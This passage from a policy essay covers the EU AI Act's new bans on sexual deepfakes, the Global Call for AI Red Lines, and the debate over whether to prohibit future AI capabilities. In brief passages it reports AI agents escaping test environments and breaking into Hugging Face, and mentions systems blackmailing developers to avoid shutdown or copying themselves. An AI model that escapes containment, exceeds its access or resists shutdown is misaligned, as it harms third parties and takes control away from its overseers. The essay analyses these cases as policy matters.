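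Some of the organisations that had campaigned for more bans objected to this one. In a joint position, *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, including ARTICLE 19, Access Now and Amnesty International, call the harms "real and severe". But they argue that lawmakers rushed the bans through by the wrong route, since the AI Act already provides for an annual review. They say lawmakers should have assessed the options properly and consulted the communities affected.

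They also think the ban on intimate material is too broad. They fear that it will affect consensual adult content, sex workers, sexual health information and security research, and that companies will filter lawful material to be safe. They argue that a provider should not be liable merely because someone can trick a general-purpose system into misbehaving.

In the preamble to the regulation, the European Parliament and Council justify the bans by saying that nudification tools have spread widely since the AI Act was adopted. They say these tools enable large-scale sexual abuse, especially of women, and that synthetic child abuse material risks normalising violence against children. They accept that the bans restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but consider this proportionate. The ban on intimate material exempts consensual images, cartoonish depictions and pictures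 of people who cannot be identified. Makers of general systems need only take reasonable measures.

The final wording addresses much of the complaint about breadth. Consensual adult content remains lawful, and a provider with adequate safeguards does not break the ban just because someone gets around them, although it must respond to misuse it observes or learns about. The worry about excessive filtering is more persuasive. A company facing a fine of up to 7% of its turnover may well block lawful nudity rather than find out what counts as "reasonable and adequate". It also has no final guidance. The day the bans took effect, the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines that runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

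EDRi and its partners object to the procedure but do not address the risk of delay. The annual review cannot change the law by itself, so if lawmakers had waited for the report of 20 May and then for a separate proposal, the apps would probably have stayed outside Article 5 well beyond December 2026. Their fear about the precedent is reasonable, though. The same regulation that added two bans also postponed the high-risk rules before they had applied, and a future majority could use a similar package to weaken a ban.

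It is far too early to judge whether the ban works, but an October 2026 audit, *Targeted and Ignored*, shows the problem it is meant to address. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 50 members, 46 of them women, were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That category is broad, and they found manipulated sexual images still online for only eight members, all women. Another 22 members had pages on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification tool next to a politician's biography or portrait.

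Most of the harm comes from small, often offshore sites, which European authorities may struggle to reach even with a clear ban. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to enforce the ban against gateway sites too, and to impose duties on app stores, payment providers and web hosts. They also note that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, while the United States and the United Kingdom require removal within 48 hours.

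### Harm thresholds, policing, migration and exports

The requirement of significant harm remains an obvious weakness in the bans on manipulation and exploitation. An authority would struggle to prove such harm when a companion chatbot gradually makes many users more dependent on it without obviously injuring any one of them. The Commission has left the meaning of significant financial harm in scams to develop through national practice. Lawmakers had a reason for the threshold, since a ban on all AI-assisted persuasion could cover ordinary advertising. The deepfake ban needs no such limit because its subject is much easier to define.

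EDRi and its partners see larger gaps in policing and migration. Police and border authorities may use emotion recognition where an employer may not, even though a suspect or an asylum seeker is no more able to refuse than an employee. If unequal power justifies the ban at work, it also supports a ban in policing and migration. The national security exemption widens the gap, because a government can take surveillance outside the AI Act by classifying it as purely a security matter. The organisations accuse lawmakers of a "selective recognition of harms", in which abuses that attract media attention lead to bans and others do not. The history of the deepfake ban fits that description, although the Commission had also found more evidence of harm from deepfakes than from emotion recognition at borders.

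The same organisations object that European companies can develop systems banned in the EU and export them. Article 5 covers supply and use within the EU, so a firm that could not sell a social scoring system to a French city could still sell it to a government outside the EU. Lawmakers justified the bans by saying that these practices violate human dignity and fundamental rights. That reason is hard to reconcile with allowing the exports, even though lawmakers could argue that a product law governs the EU's own market.

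## Should red lines also cover capabilities that do not yet exist?

Some campaigners want governments to go beyond use-based bans like those in Article 5 and prohibit certain systems because of what they can do, before the worst harm occurs. Some AI ethics scholars support such red lines, while others think debates about future dangers draw attention away from people AI is already harming.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

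The best-known version of this demand is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. It asks governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it.

The signatories come from both sides of the debate. Besides AI safety researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, they include Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, and Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI. In 2016 Crawford co-wrote an article in *Nature* arguing that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

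The declaration itself names no specific prohibition. Its website gives examples, divided into "uses" and "behaviours", but the organisers do not endorse any of them and want scientists and diplomats to settle the wording. The AI Act already deals with some of them:

| Example from the campaign | Campaign's category | Position under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | Social scoring banned; no general ban on mass surveillance |
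| AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Use | Banned since 2 December 2026 |
| AI that poses as a human | Use | Mainly a transparency duty |
| Autonomous weapons, control of nuclear weapons | Use | Outside the Act if purely military |
| Superhuman persuasion of large populations | Use | Banned only if it meets the conditions for harmful manipulation |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | No specific ban; duties for the most capable models |
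| Unauthorised self-replication or self-improvement | Behaviour | No specific ban; duties for the most capable models |
| Systems that nobody can shut down after losing control | Behaviour | No specific ban; high-risk systems will need a means of stopping them |

The campaign's categories are loose. It lists superhuman persuasion as a use, although that line depends partly on how persuasive a system is. Its line on self-replication covers systems "capable of" copying themselves without authorisation, so a company could cross it even if its system never copied itself.

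The technology news site *Gizmodo* criticised the declaration for leaving governments to decide what the red lines should be. Its article, *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, calls those details "kinda the hard part". This is a fair description of the text, though a more specific declaration would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

### Progress towards the 2026 deadline

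The campaign set a modest minimum for success. By the end of 2026, either the UN General Assembly would begin work on a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would issue a statement launching treaty talks. With less than four weeks left, governments have not agreed on a list of prohibitions and almost certainly will not by the deadline.

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the main themes of the co-chairs' summary as unequal access to AI, capacity building, human rights and the protection of children. The next session is in May 2027.

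The United States is the largest obstacle. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A day later, his science adviser gave the Security Council a similar warning about global governance. The United States did reach a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

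Smaller groups of countries have moved towards general safety promises. On 21 September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France launched its own Paris Call in November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but that CeSIA said it lacked teeth. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if they finish on time, the framework could arrive almost a year after the campaign's deadline, and it need not prohibit anything.

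The organisers have moved closer to capability-based red lines. *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), by CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. The campaign also reports that the same six concerns came up at all its workshops: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Social scoring and mass surveillance, the two practices UNESCO singled out, are not among the six.

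### Do warnings about the future crowd out present harms?

This dispute is older than the Global Call. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* about the risks of large language models, published a reply objecting to the pause and to the letter's picture of the future. They argued that the harms of AI are already here and result from what people and companies do with it, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

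AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that investigates automated decision-making, made a more developed version of the argument in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks matter but criticise longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. If every future person counts equally, a 1% chance of saving a trillion future lives is worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. By this calculation, no present injustice could outweigh even that small chance. Loi and colleagues argue that work on present risks and work on future risks could in principle support each other, but not while one side uses a method that always ranks the other's concerns lower.

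This is a strong objection to one way of setting priorities, but capability-based red lines can be justified without longtermism. An engineered pandemic would kill people who are alive today, and a government can want to prevent that even if it gives no weight to people in the distant future.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI's future risks distract people from its present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to a control group that read nothing or to groups that read five news headlines with short introductions about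 AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious these outcomes were.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants in every group considered these harms more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against a threshold of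 0.05), and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one kind of risk at a time. They are much less relevant to AlgorithmWatch's main complaint, which is about money and political access. Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and to a fellow it placed in the office of a US senator who helped lead the Senate's work on AI. An experiment in which people read five headlines cannot show whether ministries and foundations have limited staff and budgets, or what they give up when they choose one topic over another. The EU's experience gives little support to the strong version of the claim, since the same law regulates dangerous models and bans present abuses, and lawmakers extended the bans in 2026.

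### Are the forecasts good enough to justify a ban?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the academic case for existential risk. In September 2024, they searched two large scholarly databases and found 233 entries, then removed duplicates and unsuitable articles, leaving 81 peer-reviewed papers. They asked how each paper defined AI, how it estimated the likelihood and timing of disaster, and what it assumed about the economic and physical conditions for such a future.

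Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims and few careful arguments. Many papers treated AI as a rival to humans or assumed that it would become conscious. Others calculated probabilities for events that have never happened, which made guesses look precise. Almost none discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics that any advanced system would depend on. They concluded that policymakers need not prioritise these scenarios.

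That conclusion goes further than the review can support. Finding weak arguments for a danger in 81 papers does not show that the danger is unlikely, and the researchers acknowledge that their databases do not contain all publications or views. Their search also ended before the tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026. It concentrated on AI escaping human control, which requires different evidence from the risk of criminals or terrorists using AI to make weapons.

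Loi and colleagues also argue that a survey of AI researchers about extinction only collects opinions, whereas the chance that a coin lands heads is a frequency anyone can check. This is a good reason to distrust exact figures, but governments often have to act on expert judgement when no frequencies exist. The UN's scientific panel on AI said in July 2026 that policymakers need robust evidence, but the technology is changing faster than researchers can supply it. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the panel saw no guarantee against catastrophic harm. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also signed the Global Call.

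Some philosophers and scientists defend looking ahead without treating any forecast as certain. In *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar criticised both those who see nothing new in generative AI and those who focus instead on a distant superintelligence. He proposed studying the likely effects of AI agents over the next five to ten years, before they became common. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argued in *Here Be Dragons* (2016) that society should study the dangers of emerging technologies before they arrive, even though such work is bound to be uncertain. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of AI doomsday, argues that even a small probability deserves attention when the possible harm is very large. These arguments support research and preparation, but a ban needs further justification because it takes away benefits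 as well as risks.

The evidence from 2026 makes "speculative" a poor description of some of these dangers:

- **Weapons.** In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated its model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known rather than novel weapons. But Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models in the trial were from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones.
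- **Escape from testing.** In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of their testing environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the Center on International Cooperation describes.

The July incident shows that AI systems can leave a controlled environment and do damage without anyone instructing them to, but the idea that a system could permanently evade human control is still a forecast.

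### Do capability-based red lines suit AI companies?

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, has argued that AI executives talk about superhuman AI to postpone being held accountable. She made the point in The Verge's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, after a 2023 US Senate hearing. Loi and colleagues explain why the tactic might work. A company that warns of extinction loses nothing if its systems remain controllable, and if they don't, profits will no longer matter. In the meantime, it can look responsible and still resist rules on discrimination or working conditions.

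The Global Call gives this suspicion some support. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer, and it proposes building on companies' voluntary commitments. But a company that benefits from talking about a danger may not benefit from a binding rule against it. A treaty with outside inspections could force OpenAI or Anthropic to abandon a valuable model, whereas a voluntary threshold leaves that decision with the company. Whether the framing serves the industry therefore depends mainly on who sets the limit and who checks it.

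Critics of corporate power can also be concerned about future capabilities. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI. In the same speech (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*), he said that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, and that a system is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. He asked countries to agree on red lines with independent verification. Global Partners Digital, whose own proposed bans all concern present abuses, has also asked the UN's scientific panel for evidence on high-risk capabilities as well as uses.

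### Can anyone define and check a line for an unknown system?

A regulator can investigate whether an employer has used emotion recognition on staff, but will find it much harder to establish what a new model could do in untested circumstances. The World Economic Forum (2025) notes that governments would typically enforce red lines on uses through penalties after a violation, whereas red lines on behaviour may also need design requirements in advance.

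*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, suggests writing such requirements by describing one kind of behaviour that is clearly acceptable and another that clearly is not, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. This method works better for some dangers than for others. A system either copies itself to another computer without permission or it does not. "Power-seeking" is harder to define, because a program that obtains more computing power to finish a harmless task is also increasing its power.

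Under the essay's proposal, developers would have to prove before release that their system will stay within the line, as the operator of a nuclear plant must show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. The essay concedes that the developers of many current language models probably cannot do this, because nobody fully understands how these models work and users keep finding ways around their safeguards.

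If that is right, a strict red line would prohibit many systems that people use every day, not only a few dangerous future ones. Supporters accept this and say that developers should redesign their systems. Governments that want the economic benefits of AI are unlikely to agree. A weaker rule that prohibited only systems that had displayed the behaviour in agreed tests would be easier to adopt but would miss abilities that the tests failed to reveal. Some of the campaign's examples would be hard to apply even with good tests. One concerns AI that finds and exploits software flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces" repairs, but whether a system does this also depends on how fast defenders repair the flaws.

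Like capability-based red lines, the "significant harm" test in Article 5 is vague, but an authority applying Article 5 can usually examine what happened to real people.

### The case for acting before the harm

The main argument for an early ban is that some harms are irreversible. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes came too late for the victims of the Grok scandal but could still protect other people. A ban passed after the release of an engineered virus, or of a system that nobody could shut down, might come too late to help anyone. A review that excludes hypothetical incidents, as the European Commission's did, would not detect such a danger in time.

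Lawmakers need more than the possibility of irreversible harm to justify a ban, since people can imagine an irreversible disaster for almost any technology. They also need a credible account of how the harm would occur and a prohibition narrow enough to allow valuable uses.

The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons met both conditions. Governments adopted it as a protocol to the UN convention on inhumane weapons before armies had widely used such lasers. It prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but permits other military lasers even if they blind someone incidentally. The precedent shows that states can give up a weapon before it has harmed many people.

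The ban on blinding lasers is only a partial precedent for AI. Several countries, including the United States and China, had already developed the lasers, so negotiators knew exactly what they were banning. The lasers also had one obvious purpose, whereas the knowledge of biology that might help a terrorist also helps a medical researcher. Most of the treaties that the Global Call lists as models, such as those on chemical weapons, landmines and the ozone layer, followed serious harm or strong evidence of it. The UN's 2005 declaration against human reproductive cloning is a closer match, because it came before anyone was known to have cloned a person, but it is not binding.

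The EU has also legislated ahead of the evidence. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, no member state was known to run the kind of general citizen score that critics associated with China. Narrower scoring systems did exist in Europe, including a Dutch one for detecting welfare fraud that a court in The Hague had stopped in 2020. The ban on subliminal techniques was more clearly preemptive. Recital 29 of the Act mentions brain-machine interfaces and virtual reality as possible ways to deliver stimuli that people do not notice, and neither was commonly used to manipulate Europeans.

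People who support these bans therefore can't consistently object to preemptive bans as such. They can still argue that lawmakers understood discrimination and manipulation from long experience, and so could describe the forbidden practices in advance. A use is easier to describe in advance than an ability no system has yet shown.

### Duties instead of bans in the AI Act

The EU chose to regulate dangerous capabilities rather than prohibit them. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. It presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The preamble lists weapons development, loss of control and self-replication among the risks.

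The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is less than half the maximum fine for a banned practice. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

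This approach avoids the need to describe every dangerous ability in the law. The computing threshold is easy to check, but it measures how much computation went into training a model, not what the model can do. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 partly addresses this. Companies that sign it must decide in advance which levels of risk are unacceptable and must not proceed with a model that exceeds them. This resembles a capability-based red line, except that each company sets its own. A model able to copy itself without authorisation remains lawful in the EU if the provider keeps the risk under control, whereas the Global Call's example of a red line would prohibit anyone from developing it.
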